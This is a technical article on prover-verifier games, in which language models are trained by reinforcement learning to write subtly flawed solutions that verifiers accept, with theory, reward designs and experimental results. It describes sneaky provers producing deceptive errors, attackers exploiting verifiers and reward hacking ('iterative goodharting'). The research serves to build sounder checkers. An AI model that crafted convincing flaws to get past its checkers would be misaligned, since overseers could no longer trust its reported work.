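# Training models to write subtly flawed solutions that a verifier must catch

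## What a sneaky prover is and why anyone would train one

A sneaky prover is a language model trained to write wrong solutions that a second model accepts as right. The second model, the verifier, reads a problem and a proposed solution and scores how likely the solution is to be correct. Researchers train the two against each other, mostly on mathematics problems and sometimes on code, and use the sneaky prover's wrong solutions as training examples for the verifier.

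Developers use verifiers to pick the best of several candidate solutions, to score a model's attempts while it trains, and to help people review work that is too long or too hard to check unaided. A score alone is not much use to a human reviewer, so some verifiers, called critics, also explain in writing what is wrong. All verifiers have to be trained on some flawed solutions, and those solutions must be reliably labeled as flawed. For training a critic, it also helps to know where the flaw is.

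### Why flawed solutions are hard to come by

Competition archives are full of correct solutions but hold almost no incorrect ones, as Yang, Wang and colleagues note in *ProofVerifier* (2026), a project that trained models to judge mathematical proofs. Language models make plenty of mistakes that could supply them, but finding and labelling those mistakes takes a lot of work.

Labelling wrong steps by hand takes a lot of expert time. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions that leading models had written to recent olympiad problems, and hired mathematicians to grade every step. Grading the 1,860 steps took more than 500 hours, including review, or about 16 minutes per step. Of these steps, 780 were wrong, so each labelled wrong step took about 40 minutes of expert time. This produced only a test set, and training a verifier takes far more data.

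Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add in *SPC* that models change quickly, so annotations of last year's errors may not fit the errors of this year's models. A single reasoning step also has no official answer to compare it with, so people can disagree about what counts as incorrect. Labelling by hand becomes harder as models improve, because it takes longer when problems are harder and errors subtler (*DeepSeekMath-V2*, 2025).

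Saving labelling time alone is now a weaker reason to train a sneaky prover, though. Yang and colleagues estimate that labelling their roughly 20,000 proofs by hand, only as right or wrong, would have taken at least 1,200 hours, but they spent fewer than 100. Three language models gave each proof five verdicts in total, and the researchers kept only the proofs on which all five agreed. People then checked samples from each batch and threw out whole batches that did badly. In the last two training iterations of *DeepSeekMath-V2*, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely.

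But keeping only the examples that the judges agree on removes errors subtle enough to split them. Errors subtle enough to fool every judge stay in the data with the wrong label, unless a human spot check happens to catch them. Flaws that current checkers miss but that have trustworthy labels therefore remain scarce. A sneaky prover is one way to produce them in bulk.

### Natural errors, planted flaws and learned flaws

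Flawed solutions can come from three sources, and a small example shows how they differ. Mara buys 5 boxes of 12 pencils. She gives a quarter of the pencils to her class, then loses 8. How many does she have left? The right answer is 37, because she starts with 60, gives away 15 and loses 8 of the remaining 45. Here are three invented wrong solutions.

| Source | Wrong solution | What went wrong |
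|---|---|---|
| Natural error | 5 × 12 = 60. A quarter of 60 is 15. 15 − 8 = 7. | The solver carried on with the pencils given away instead of the pencils kept. |
| Planted flaw | 5 × 12 = 60. A quarter of 60 is 15. 60 − 15 = 45. 45 + 8 = 53. | A fixed rule turned one minus sign into a plus. |
| Learned flaw | 5 × 12 = 60. After losing 8, Mara has 52. She gives away a quarter of these, 13, and keeps 39. | Every calculation is right, but the loss now comes before the gift. |

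A natural error is one that a person or model makes while trying to get the right answer. A planted flaw is one that a person, a fixed rule or a prompt introduces on purpose, with no training against a verifier. For one data set in *FindTheFlaws* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues had experts write flawed solutions to graduate-level science questions; other flaws in the collection came from models prompted to introduce them. A learned flaw comes from a model trained against a verifier. In the pencil example, the verifier might have become good at checking sums but poor at checking whether they fit the story. Training would then push the prover toward correct sums that don't fit the story.

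Nothing in the three texts proves where they came from, since a pupil in a hurry could also swap the gift and the loss. The terms describe how an error arose, so comparing sources requires looking at many errors to see which kinds occur and how often. Some methods are also close to the border between natural and deliberate errors. Yang and colleagues cut key steps out of a correct proof and had a model fill the gaps. The model's mistakes count as natural errors because nobody told it to get anything wrong, but the researchers had created the gaps where those mistakes occurred.

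### How the contest works

A prover is any model that writes a solution for a verifier to judge. Most later work builds on the set-up that Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They used a single prover and named its role in the prompt. In both roles the prover earned reward for solutions that the verifier scored highly, but the solutions had to be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky role. They called the verifier's score convincingness.

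The verifier learns by supervised training. It predicts the label of each solution in a labelled set, and an optimiser adjusts its parameters to bring the predictions closer to the correct labels. The prover learns by reinforcement learning, which doesn't require examples of good fakes. It writes many attempts, a program scores each one, and the optimiser makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

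A round consists of training the verifier and then the prover. The first verifier trains only on ordinary output from the starting model, including its natural errors. Each later verifier also trains on what the provers wrote in earlier rounds, so a trick that worked once should stop working. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a plain-language account of the same experiment, shows two solutions the sneaky prover wrote to the same problem. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover correctly calculates Shawna's age as 9 but then writes that 5 times 9 is 36. In round 3, it does both multiplications correctly but uses the wrong number from the problem in the first one, multiplying 3 by 5 to make Shawna 15 and her father 75. OpenAI picked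 these two examples for display, so they illustrate the idea of a subtler flaw but are not measured results.

The labels take almost no work to produce, because a program compares the final answer with the known one. If they differ, the solution is wrong, however good it looks. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, also give their sneaky model the right answer. Without it, the model would have to solve the problem to know which answer to avoid.

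However, in the simple form described here, the method needs problems with known answers, which rules out most proofs. A mismatched answer also shows that a solution contains a flaw, but not where it is. That may be enough to train a verifier, but a critic has to name the flaw. A person who plants a bug can write down what it is while planting it.

Chen and colleagues work on a smaller scale. Their "sneaky generator" turns one correct reasoning step into an incorrect one, and a critic then judges that step. If the critic misses the error, the generator gets a reward of +1 and the critic gets −1; if the critic catches it, the rewards are reversed. The location of the flaw is known from the start, but the researchers need some way to establish that the altered step is wrong, since no answer key covers single steps.

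### Where the idea comes from

The words "prover" and "verifier" come from the theory of computation. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) traces them to 1985 work on interactive proofs by Goldwasser and colleagues. In an interactive proof, a reliable verifier with limited computing power exchanges messages with a much more powerful prover whose messages may be false. A good protocol is complete, meaning that some prover can always convince the verifier of a true claim, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince it of a false one. Under reasonable assumptions, a weak verifier can solve many more kinds of problem this way than it could alone, with only a small risk of accepting a false claim.

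In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used neural networks as both prover and verifier and let them learn the protocol. The prover always argued for the answer "yes", even when that was wrong. One task was to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus if there was one, and otherwise those of the most plus-like patch it could find. The verifier looked at that location and accepted only if the plus was there. The same prover was therefore helpful on some images and adversarial on others. A word problem has no fixed "yes" to argue for, and Kirchner and colleagues used separate helpful and sneaky roles.

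The other half of the idea came from research on critics. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to point out faults in summaries. They tested the models on naturally occurring flaws and on flaws that people had written to mislead, and found that human reviewers who saw the models' critiques reported about 50% more problems. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained critics largely on code into which paid contractors had inserted bugs, a procedure they called tampering. In their closing discussion, they suggested that trained models might insert the bugs instead, but left this to future work.

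The paper by Kirchner and colleagues appeared the next month, also from OpenAI and with two authors in common. It studied legibility, meaning how reliably a reader can tell whether a solution is correct, and used the sneaky prover to give the verifier flawed solutions to catch. But as the rounds went by, people working under time pressure became worse at judging the sneaky solutions. The researchers therefore suggested in an aside that the sneaky prover "might be useful as a tampering model for training critique models". They did not train a critic on the sneaky solutions, and they describe the human test behind the remark as a pilot with design flaws.

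### Hard to detect and natural are different things

How hard a flaw is to detect is measured by how often a given person or model misses it. How natural it is depends on how often a given person or model would produce it while aiming for the right answer. Natural flaws aren't always hard to detect. For example, mistaking the pencils given away for the pencils kept is an ordinary slip, but an attentive reader catches it at once. A bizarre step that no solver would take by accident might get past nearly everyone if it were buried in two pages of needless algebra.

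McAleese and colleagues found that bugs inserted by contractors were harder for people to catch than bugs from ordinary model output, but also less like the errors models really make. Part of the difference in difficulty comes from selection, because a reviewer had already noticed all the natural bugs in their data. The comparison therefore left out the natural errors that nobody noticed, which are the ones a critic would be most useful for catching.

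We can measure how closely planted errors resemble natural ones without using a checker. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) compared planted arithmetic errors with the errors that models made on the same kind of multiplication task, and found that the planted ones covered nearly all of the natural ones. The program that planted errors gave a probability above 15% to the model's exact mistake in 70% of the solutions for Qwen2.5 and 30% for gemma-3. Planted flaws can therefore be very natural, at least in tasks with as few possible mistakes as multiplication. Even so, the training failed to teach the models to correct themselves. Correcting oneself is a different skill from checking someone else's work, but the result suggests that planted errors can resemble natural ones without being useful for training.

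In open-ended mathematics, the concern is instead that injected errors may not represent the ones models make on their own, which is why Pandit and colleagues did not use them in their test. The same doubt can apply to learned flaws, because the sneaky prover is rewarded for wrong solutions that score highly, whether or not their errors resemble natural ones. In the training of Kirchner and colleagues, the closest thing to a reward for resemblance is a small penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Recchia and colleagues suspect that flaws written by experts may include kinds of error that adversarial training alone would miss.

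If developers use the verifier's score as a reward for training another model, however, that model's errors will drift toward the ones the verifier misses, even though nobody intended it to make errors. A sneaky prover's flaws could then be a fair preview of natural errors. This argument is much weaker if the verifier only checks the work of models that never trained against it.

Researchers therefore need to measure whether learned flaws are closer than planted ones to the subtle errors models make naturally, and a high rate of fooling the verifier is not enough to show this. A more basic question is when the training collapses, so that further rounds stop improving the verifier or make the models worse. Collapse can be hard to detect from the outside. OpenAI describes training as finished once the sneaky prover can no longer produce wrong solutions that convince the verifier. This could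 happen because the verifier has become good at judging correctness, but also because the sneaky prover has got stuck, or because the verifier has learned to recognise the sneaky prover's style and marks down everything written in it.

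## Theory: what the game guarantees at equilibrium

The game is at equilibrium when no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Under strong assumptions, a verifier at equilibrium never accepts a wrong solution. The theorems do not establish what the sneaky prover's solutions look like at equilibrium, or that training real models ever reaches one.

### Completeness, soundness and the players' goals

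For a problem x and a written solution z, let c(x, z) be 1 if the solution reaches the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. The verifier gives the solution a score v(x, z) between 0 and 1. The helpful prover writes h(x) and the sneaky prover writes s(x). Kirchner and colleagues define the two halves of checkability as follows:

- Completeness: for every problem x, c(x, h(x)) = 1 and v(x, h(x)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every problem x and every prover s′ from the same model family, if c(x, s′(x)) = 0, then v(x, s′(x)) = 0.

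Soundness covers every prover in the family, including those nobody has trained. Completeness only requires the verifier to accept one correct solution per problem. A verifier that accepted one standard write-up per problem and rejected all other correct solutions could therefore satisfy both definitions, though it would judge ordinary solutions poorly.

The verifier's loss measures how far its scores are from the truth, with equal weight on the two provers:

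loss = ½ E[ℓ(v(x, h(x)), c(x, h(x)))] + ½ E[ℓ(v(x, s(x)), c(x, s(x)))]

Here E is the average over problems, and ℓ is any measure of error that is zero when the score matches the truth and positive otherwise.

The prover earns a reward r(v, q), where v is the verifier's score and q shows whether the solution fits the prover's role. So q is 1 for a correct solution in the helpful role or an incorrect one in the sneaky role, and 0 otherwise. The theorem needs the reward to meet two conditions:

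- Role condition: r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for all scores v₁ and v₂. A solution that fits the role always earns more than one that doesn't, however convincing either of them is.
- Score condition: r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂. Among solutions that fit the role, a more convincing one earns more.

A reward of v for a solution that fits the role, and −1 for one that doesn't, meets both conditions.

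### Why the verifier is sound at equilibrium

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, knowing that the other, the follower, will make its best reply. Here the verifier leads and the prover follows in both of its roles. According to Theorem 1 of Kirchner and colleagues, which assumes that a prover can be any function from problems to solutions, a verifier and a helpful prover are complete and sound if and only if they belong to a Stackelberg equilibrium of this game.

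Suppose the verifier and the helpful prover are complete and sound, and let the sneaky prover write any incorrect solution to each problem. The helpful prover earns r(1, 1), the highest possible reward. The sneaky prover earns r(0, 1), because a sound verifier gives every wrong solution a score of 0. Another wrong solution would earn it the same reward, and a correct one would earn less under the role condition. The verifier's loss is zero, so it can't improve by changing its strategy either. The three strategies therefore form an equilibrium.

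The proof of the converse is by contradiction and starts from an equilibrium. It takes the verifier's loss there to be zero, because the verifier, as leader, could have achieved zero loss by choosing a complete and sound scoring rule. This assumes that such a rule is among the verifier's options, which is a strong assumption when the verifier is a small model.

The role condition implies that if the helpful prover got some problem wrong, it could earn more by writing a correct solution. If its solution were correct but scored below 1, the verifier's loss would be above zero. Neither can happen at equilibrium, so completeness holds.

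Now suppose the verifier is unsound, meaning it gives some wrong solution a score above 0. Since its loss is zero, it scores the sneaky prover's current solution to that problem accurately. If the current solution is wrong, the verifier gives it a 0, so by the score condition the overrated solution would earn the prover a higher reward. If the current solution is correct, the overrated solution would earn a higher reward by the role condition. In both cases the sneaky prover's current solution is not its best reply, which contradicts equilibrium.

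### What happens to subtle flaws

In a simplified version of the earlier pencil problem, only three solutions exist. The correct solution gives 37. A crude wrong solution adds the 8 lost pencils instead of subtracting them and gives 53. A subtle wrong solution swaps the gift and the loss and gives 39. The prover earns v for a solution that fits its role and −1 for one that doesn't, and the verifier's error is the squared difference between its score and the truth. The helpful prover always writes the correct solution, so only the sneaky prover's choice varies.

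| Scores for right, crude, subtle | Sneaky prover's reward for each | Its best choice | Verifier's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0.8 | −1, 0, 0.8 | Subtle | 0.32 |
| 1, 0, 0.1 | −1, 0, 0.1 | Subtle | 0.005 |
| 1, 0.3, 0.1 | −1, 0.3, 0.1 | Crude | 0.045 |
| 1, 0, 0 | −1, 0, 0 | Crude or subtle | 0 |

If the verifier gives the subtle solution a score of 0.8, the sneaky prover's best choice is to write it. Cutting that score to 0.1 makes the loss much smaller, but the subtle solution is still the best choice. The exploitation stops only when the score reaches 0, because the sneaky prover then gets the same reward from the crude solution as from the subtle one.

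The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the flaws are subtle or natural at equilibrium. In the proof by Kirchner and colleagues, the sneaky prover's solution is "an arbitrary incorrect solution". Subtle flaws can arise before equilibrium, while the verifier still overrates them, but this depends on which errors the verifier learns to reject first. With scores of 1, 0.3 and 0.1, the crude solution gets the highest reward, because the sneaky prover's reward depends on what this verifier misses, not on what a person would find hard to see. Anyone who wants subtle flaws for training a critic should probably save them from the intermediate rounds.

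The one way a subtle flaw can keep its advantage at equilibrium is if the verifier is too weak to tell the subtle solution from the correct one. It must then give both the same score, u, so its loss is ½(1 − u)² + ½u², which is smallest at u = 0.5. The sneaky prover keeps writing the subtle solution and earning 0.5, and the verifier is neither complete nor sound. More examples of this flaw would not help that verifier, although they might help a stronger one.

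### Why the verifier has to move first

Anil and colleagues, whose prover always argues for "yes", studied how the result depends on the order of play by comparing eight arrangements. These differ in who commits to a strategy first and in when the players learn the problem. Every equilibrium is complete and sound only in the two arrangements where the verifier commits first, before it sees the problem. Anil and colleagues assume that some complete and sound rule is available to the verifier, which seems to be a weaker assumption than the one Kirchner and colleagues make in their theorem.

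If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to tell the verifier nothing. Suppose half the true answers are "yes" and the verifier cannot work them out alone. The prover's loss is −log p, where p is the probability the verifier gives to "yes". Honest messages would lead the verifier to set p to 1 in half the cases and 0 in the rest, where the prover's loss would be infinite. Sending the same message every time would keep p at 0.5, for a loss of about 0.69 per case. Partial information would also leave the prover worse off, because any spread of probabilities that averages 0.5 gives a higher average loss. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone".

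If the verifier already knows the problem when it picks its strategy, it can always give that problem's answer and never learn to check anything. If both players commit at the same time, a complete and sound protocol is always a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone. But there is also a bad equilibrium in which the verifier ignores every message. The prover then gains nothing by sending useful messages, and the verifier gains nothing by reading them.

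They also proved a convergence result for a very small game. The prover sees a bit, 0 or 1, and always tries to make the verifier answer 1. It cannot send the message "1" when the bit is 0, or "0" when the bit is 1, but it can always send one of several ambiguous messages. If both players learn at the same time by gradient descent with reasonable step sizes, the prover learns to send "1" whenever the bit is 1, and the verifier learns to answer 1 only when it receives that message. If the prover leads, it ends up sending only ambiguous messages.

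Anil and colleagues searched for a Nash equilibrium, which is easier to compute, and then checked whether it was also the kind they wanted. They froze the verifier and either trained the prover further or optimised its messages directly against the verifier. High accuracy during training would not have been enough evidence, because the verifier might only have learned some telltale feature of that prover's messages. On the plus-sign task, at least 99% of the frozen verifier's "yes" answers were still right under both attacks. The figure was zero for a verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover. Anil and colleagues point out that the more reliable verifier might still accept some wrong messages that are hard to find.

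Kirchner and colleagues' training rounds only partly match a game in which the verifier leads. Their verifier trains first in each round, but on existing solutions, whereas a true leader would minimise its loss on the solutions the next prover will write in response.

### When the verifier cannot avoid all errors

The equilibrium results so far depend on a verifier that makes no errors. Hammond and Adam-Day argue that this requirement severely limits Anil and colleagues' protocol. Classical interactive proofs get much of their power from allowing a small probability of accepting a false claim. Without it, they can handle only problems in NP, the class in which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly.

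Hammond and Adam-Day therefore use a looser standard. Let ε_c be the largest probability that the verifier rejects a true claim from the intended prover, and let ε_s be the largest probability that it accepts a false claim from any prover. They call a proof system valid if ε_c + ε_s < 1. They construct a problem that has a valid system, but for which a verifier-led equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for validity.

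The problem is that the loss is averaged, so a verifier that cannot get everything right will lower its loss by favoring common cases over rare ones. In their example, one input can be so common that the verifier does best by accepting nearly everything, as long as it gets that input right. A theorem about average loss then no longer guarantees correct verdicts on rare cases. The theorem of Kirchner and colleagues has the same weakness when the verifier cannot reach zero loss, as with the verifier that scored both pencil solutions at 0.5.

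To fix this, Hammond and Adam-Day replace average losses with worst-case ones. The verifier minimises its worst error on true claims plus its worst error on false claims, and the prover minimises the first error minus the second. With these losses, a system is valid if and only if it is an approximate verifier-led equilibrium. These losses also make training much harder. A finite set of examples is not enough to compute the worst case over all possible inputs. Following the leader's true gradient also requires inverting a matrix whose size grows with the square of the number of prover parameters, which is not feasible for a large model. Hammond and Adam-Day discuss more practical approximations but did not use the more advanced ones in their experiments.

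### Does training converge?

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) makes the strongest convergence claim, for a method called APRM. A generator rewrites one correct reasoning step, and a process reward model, acting as the verifier, judges whether the result is correct. The generator gets +1 if the step is wrong and the verifier accepts it, 0 if the step is wrong but the verifier catches it, and −1 if the step is still correct. The verifier gets +1 for a right judgement and −1 for a wrong one. Each player also gets a penalty for drifting from its starting model and an entropy bonus for keeping its choices varied.

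Their first theorem is that this game has at least one Nash equilibrium, which follows from standard results because the players have finitely many possible outputs and the penalties are well behaved. But an equilibrium need not contain a good verifier. In the formal game, the verifier's reward comes only from steps that the generator has written. Leaving the penalties aside, it is therefore a Nash equilibrium for the generator to write only wrong steps and the verifier to reject everything. This verifier is useless, but it is always right, and the generator earns 0 and could only lose by writing a correct step. The actual training avoids this problem by taking half of the verifier's examples from correct reference solutions, which the formal game leaves out.

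Juneja and colleagues state in a footnote that gradient-based training may not find an equilibrium even if one exists, and that they do not claim they can find it. In their introduction, however, they refer to "provable linear-rate convergence", meaning that the distance to the equilibrium shrinks by at least a fixed proportion at each step. They argue that the penalties make each player's utility strongly concave in its own policy, so that it curves downward by at least a fixed amount. This is supposed to make the whole game strongly monotone, which roughly means that the players' combined updates always pull them back toward a single equilibrium. A suitable optimiser converges at a linear rate in a strongly monotone game.

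The middle part does not hold in general. A game with two numbers as strategies is enough to test it. One player chooses x, the other chooses y, and their utilities are:

u₁ = −t x²/2 + a xy

u₂ = −t y²/2 + b xy

For any positive t, each utility is strongly concave in the player's own variable. The game is strongly monotone if, for any two pairs of strategies that differ by Δx and Δy, t Δx² + t Δy² − (a + b) Δx Δy is at least some fixed positive multiple of Δx² + Δy². This is hardest to satisfy when Δx and Δy are equal in size, where it requires t > |a + b|/2. In a zero-sum game, b = −a, so any positive t is enough. Juneja and colleagues stress that their game is not zero-sum, so they need to show that the penalties outweigh the interaction between the players.

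With t = 1 and a = b = 3, the condition fails badly. Gradient ascent changes x at a rate of −x + 3y and y at a rate of −y + 3x, so from x = y = 1 both grow without limit. Gradient ascent can still converge when the condition fails, as it does with t = 1, a = 4 and b = 0. In that case, y shrinks to zero on its own and x follows.

The coefficients in the paper are far too small to meet the condition. Let x be the probability that the generator writes a particular wrong step instead of a correct one, and let y be the probability that the verifier accepts that wrong step. The generator's reward contains xy and the verifier's contains −2xy, so |a + b|/2 is 0.5. The drift penalty and the entropy bonus each have a coefficient of 0.01. At a probability of 0.5, each contributes a curvature of 0.04, for a total of 0.08. The convergence proof in the appendix assumes strong monotonicity without showing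 that this game has it. The convergence guarantee therefore doesn't apply to the game used in training, though the training may still converge for other reasons.

The appendix also covers mode collapse, in which a generator ends up producing only a few outputs. With a drift penalty of strength τ, the generator's best policy gives each output a probability proportional to π₀ exp(V/τ), where π₀ is its probability under the starting model and V is its expected reward. Since this probability is never exactly zero, Juneja and colleagues conclude that the generator cannot collapse. But it can still collapse in practice, because the probabilities of most outputs can be tiny. Even with the entropy bonus included, one extra point of expected reward multiplies an output's odds by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹.

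The formula is more useful for predicting what an indifferent sneaky prover will do. If a sound verifier gives every wrong solution the same score, the rewards cancel out, and wrong solutions appear in the same proportions as under the starting model. Kirchner and colleagues use a drift penalty of this kind, and their prompt for the sneaky role asks for a subtle flaw. At a perfect equilibrium, their sneaky prover should therefore return toward the flaws that the prompt alone would produce. Those flaws are much like planted ones, so training would have removed the difference that made learned flaws interesting.

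### Assumptions that real training breaks

The theorem of Kirchner and colleagues assumes that the prover can write any solution, but a language model has a realistic chance of producing only some of them. Suppose the sneaky prover in the pencil example never writes the subtle solution. A verifier that gives that solution 0.8 then has zero loss, so training won't correct it, even though a different prover could fool it immediately. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately define soundness relative to provers from the same model family, so a verifier that meets their definition may still fail against a stronger model or a person.

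Provers don't play best responses either, because reinforcement learning runs for a limited number of steps and small differences in reward are hard to detect. Kirchner and colleagues stopped some rounds once the sneaky prover's wrong solutions were as convincing as the helpful prover's correct ones, whether or not more convincing wrong solutions existed. The theorem also treats the two roles as independent, but they share one set of weights, so improving one can make the other worse.

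The reward that worked best in the experiments also breaks the role condition. It gives −1 to every solution that scores below its batch's average, even one that fits the role, but a smaller penalty to a solution that doesn't fit the role and scores slightly above average. A reward that put the role first, as the theory requires, led to worse training, so following the theorem more closely doesn't guarantee better results.

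The proof also assumes that the verifier is right on every problem that can occur, but a real verifier trains on a sample. Hammond and Adam-Day show that minimising average error on a sample can control the worst case, but only under two conditions, neither of which always holds. The worst error in the sample has to be close to the worst error overall, and the model with the lowest average error has to do nearly as well on its worst case as the best model could.

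A guarantee against every prover is easier to get when the check has a known chance of exposing an error. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of a conference schedule with J requirements. If the schedule breaks any of them, checking one requirement at random exposes the problem with probability at least 1/J, whatever the model defending the schedule writes. The paper's guarantees still hold if the person checking makes mistakes, as long as there is a limit on how often this happens. A learned verifier comes with no such limit. Researchers can measure its error rate on solutions they have collected, but that rate may not hold for the next prover that trains against it.

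## Training runs with whole solutions

Kirchner and colleagues tested the robustness of their verifiers by training new provers to fool the verifier from each round and counting the training steps this took. The number of steps generally rose over the rounds, which is the most direct evidence so far that training on a sneaky prover's solutions makes a verifier harder to fool.

### Data and models

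The problems came from GSM, a public collection of grade-school word problems, and from ChatGPT, which wrote about 100,000 more. Kirchner and colleagues added the ChatGPT problems so that a shortage would not limit training. Some of these may have wrong answers, but in a preliminary check, verifiers trained on them did about as well as verifiers trained on the GSM problems.

The prover trained on a random half of the problems and the verifier on the other half. If both had trained on the same problems, the verifier could have memorised the answers and judged the prover's solutions only by their final answers.

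The prover and verifier both belonged to the GPT-4 family and had light training on mathematical writing. Kirchner and colleagues express the verifier's size as its pretraining compute divided by the prover's. In their main run, this ratio was one thousandth.

### One round of training

In round 0, the verifier trains only on the starting model's solutions. In later rounds, solutions from the provers of all earlier rounds replace some of these, with an equal share from each round. Every prover contributes as many correct solutions as incorrect ones.

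The verifier trains on pairs of solutions to the same problem. For a correct solution z₊ and a wrong solution z₋, its loss is:

loss = −log σ(V(x, z₊) − V(x, z₋))

Here V is the verifier's score, which can be any number, and σ turns the difference between the scores into a probability. If the correct solution scores 0.5 and the wrong one 2.0, the loss is 1.70. Swapping the two scores would reduce it to 0.20. The loss depends only on the difference, so adding 100 to every score for a problem would not change it. A small extra penalty therefore keeps the scores near zero.

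A fresh copy of the starting prover then trains against the finished verifier with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The prover plays the helpful role half the time and the sneaky role the other half. The sneaky prompt describes the flaw as a study aid and includes a warning of negative feedback if the flaw is too obvious or leaves the answer unchanged.

Both models restart from their original weights each round, and only the solutions carry over. The verifier always gets the same number of solutions per problem and the same amount of training, so if a later verifier is better, the cause must be the solutions it was trained on. But Kirchner and colleagues did not train a verifier on flaws produced by the sneaky prompt alone, without reinforcement learning, so their runs don't show how much of the improvement depended on learned flaws rather than prompted ones.

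### Three rewards for the prover

Kirchner and colleagues tried three rewards:

- **Signed relative convincingness**, or the signed reward. Each solution's score is compared with the average of its batch, a set of attempts at one problem in one role. A solution at or below the average earns −1. A solution above it earns its lead over the average if it fits the role, and minus that lead if it doesn't.
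- **Correctness-gated convincingness**, or the gated reward. A solution that fits the role earns its score. Any other solution earns −2, which is lower than practically every score.
- **Convincingness alone**, or the score-only reward. Every solution earns its score, and there are no roles.

Suppose the prover, in the sneaky role, writes four solutions to one problem, and only one reaches the right answer. Their scores average zero, so each solution's lead over the average equals its score. The last column shows what a prover without a role would receive for the same four solutions.

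| Verifier's score | Final answer | Signed reward | Gated reward | Score-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Wrong | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | Right | −0.5 | −2 | 0.5 |
| −1.0 | Wrong | −1 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| −1.5 | Wrong | −1 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

All three rewards favor the convincing wrong solution, but they differ in which solutions they discourage. Reinforcement learning makes a solution less likely if its reward is lower than the prover's usual reward. The batch's average reward can approximate that usual reward (PPO uses a learned estimate).

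Under the signed reward, the average is −0.125. The correct solution's reward is 0.375 below average, and the two unconvincing wrong solutions are each 0.875 below, so the prover moves away from unconvincing writing faster than from right answers. Under the gated reward, the average is −0.625, and the correct solution is 1.375 below it, much further than either unconvincing wrong solution. The prover then mainly learns to avoid the right answer, even if what it writes instead is unconvincing. The score-only reward makes the correct solution more likely because its reward is above average.

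The signed reward discourages correct solutions when they score high. A correct solution that scored 1.5 above the average would earn −1.5, less than an unconvincing flawed one would earn.

The same four solutions would earn different rewards in the helpful role. The signed reward would give them −2.0, 0.5, −1 and −1, penalizing a convincing error twice as heavily as an unconvincing one. The gated reward would give all three wrong solutions −2, no matter how convincing they were.

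Kirchner and colleagues used the signed reward for their main experiments. With the gated reward, the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool.

### How hard the verifier became to fool

Within each round, the prover became steadily more convincing to the verifier in both its helpful and sneaky roles. In the first few rounds, its wrong sneaky solutions ended up scoring at least as high as its correct helpful ones. With each successive round, the prover took longer to get the share of sneaky solutions that were accidentally right below 10%.

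That delay could have come from the prover instead of the verifier, since the two roles share one set of weights. To rule this out, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate attackers that only tried to fool the verifier, one with each of the three rewards. An attacker with the signed or gated reward succeeded once 95% of its solutions were wrong and the wrong ones scored as high, on average, as the helpful prover's correct solutions. The score-only attacker succeeded once its accuracy fell below 20%, since by then its high scores came mostly from wrong answers.

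Over five rounds, all three attackers needed more and more steps to find an exploit. When the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's compute, the signed and score-only attackers kept finding exploits until round 4, but when it had a hundredth, no attacker found one after round 0 within 8,000 steps.

These results measure how hard it is to fool the verifier with one method. All the attackers learned by reinforcement learning, as the sneaky prover had, and Kirchner and colleagues call their set of attacks far from complete. A verifier that resists one method may not resist another. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of how errors in verifiers affect training, describes a process reward model that withstood gradient attacks, which use a model's internal workings to search for inputs that mislead it. But a model trained against the same verifier found a way to exploit it.

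Kirchner and colleagues also used a test called balanced best-of-n. For each test problem, they sampled up to 2,560 solutions from the helpful prover and formed sets of n, half correct and half wrong. The verifier then picked the solution it scored highest. A random pick would be right half the time whatever the prover's accuracy, so a better prover does not automatically raise the result. A large n makes the test hard because the verifier fails if it scores even one wrong solution above all the correct ones.

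Later verifiers did better on this test too. This result is more relevant to natural errors, because the helpful prover was rewarded for correct solutions and made these mistakes anyway. But each verifier judged only solutions from its own round, and the helpful prover had meanwhile been learning to write solutions that the verifier could judge, so some of the improvement may come from changes in the prover. Giving every verifier the same fixed set of solutions would have separated the two effects.

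### Training without a sneaky role

A verifier can also train on wrong solutions from a prover that wasn't told to write them. In one arm of the experiment, Kirchner and colleagues dropped the roles and used the score-only reward. They called this "iterative goodharting", after Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it.

A prover trained this way becomes more accurate at first, since correct solutions tend to score well. Eventually it finds wrong solutions that score even better, and its accuracy collapses. Kirchner and colleagues stopped each round when accuracy fell below 20%. They then collected equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from every saved stage of the prover's training and mixed them into the next verifier's data.

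The resulting errors are hard to classify as natural or learned. The prover wasn't trained to be wrong, but its reward favored correct solutions over incorrect ones only where the verifier could distinguish them.

The verifiers generally improved. The prover took longer to reach the point of collapse in later rounds, although this partly reversed for verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute. Verifiers with between three thousandths and a hundredth of the prover's compute gained the most. Among verifiers with up to a hundredth of the prover's compute, larger ones needed fewer rounds before the prover could no longer exploit them within 8,000 steps. Balanced best-of-n results also rose for the one size for which Kirchner and colleagues report them.

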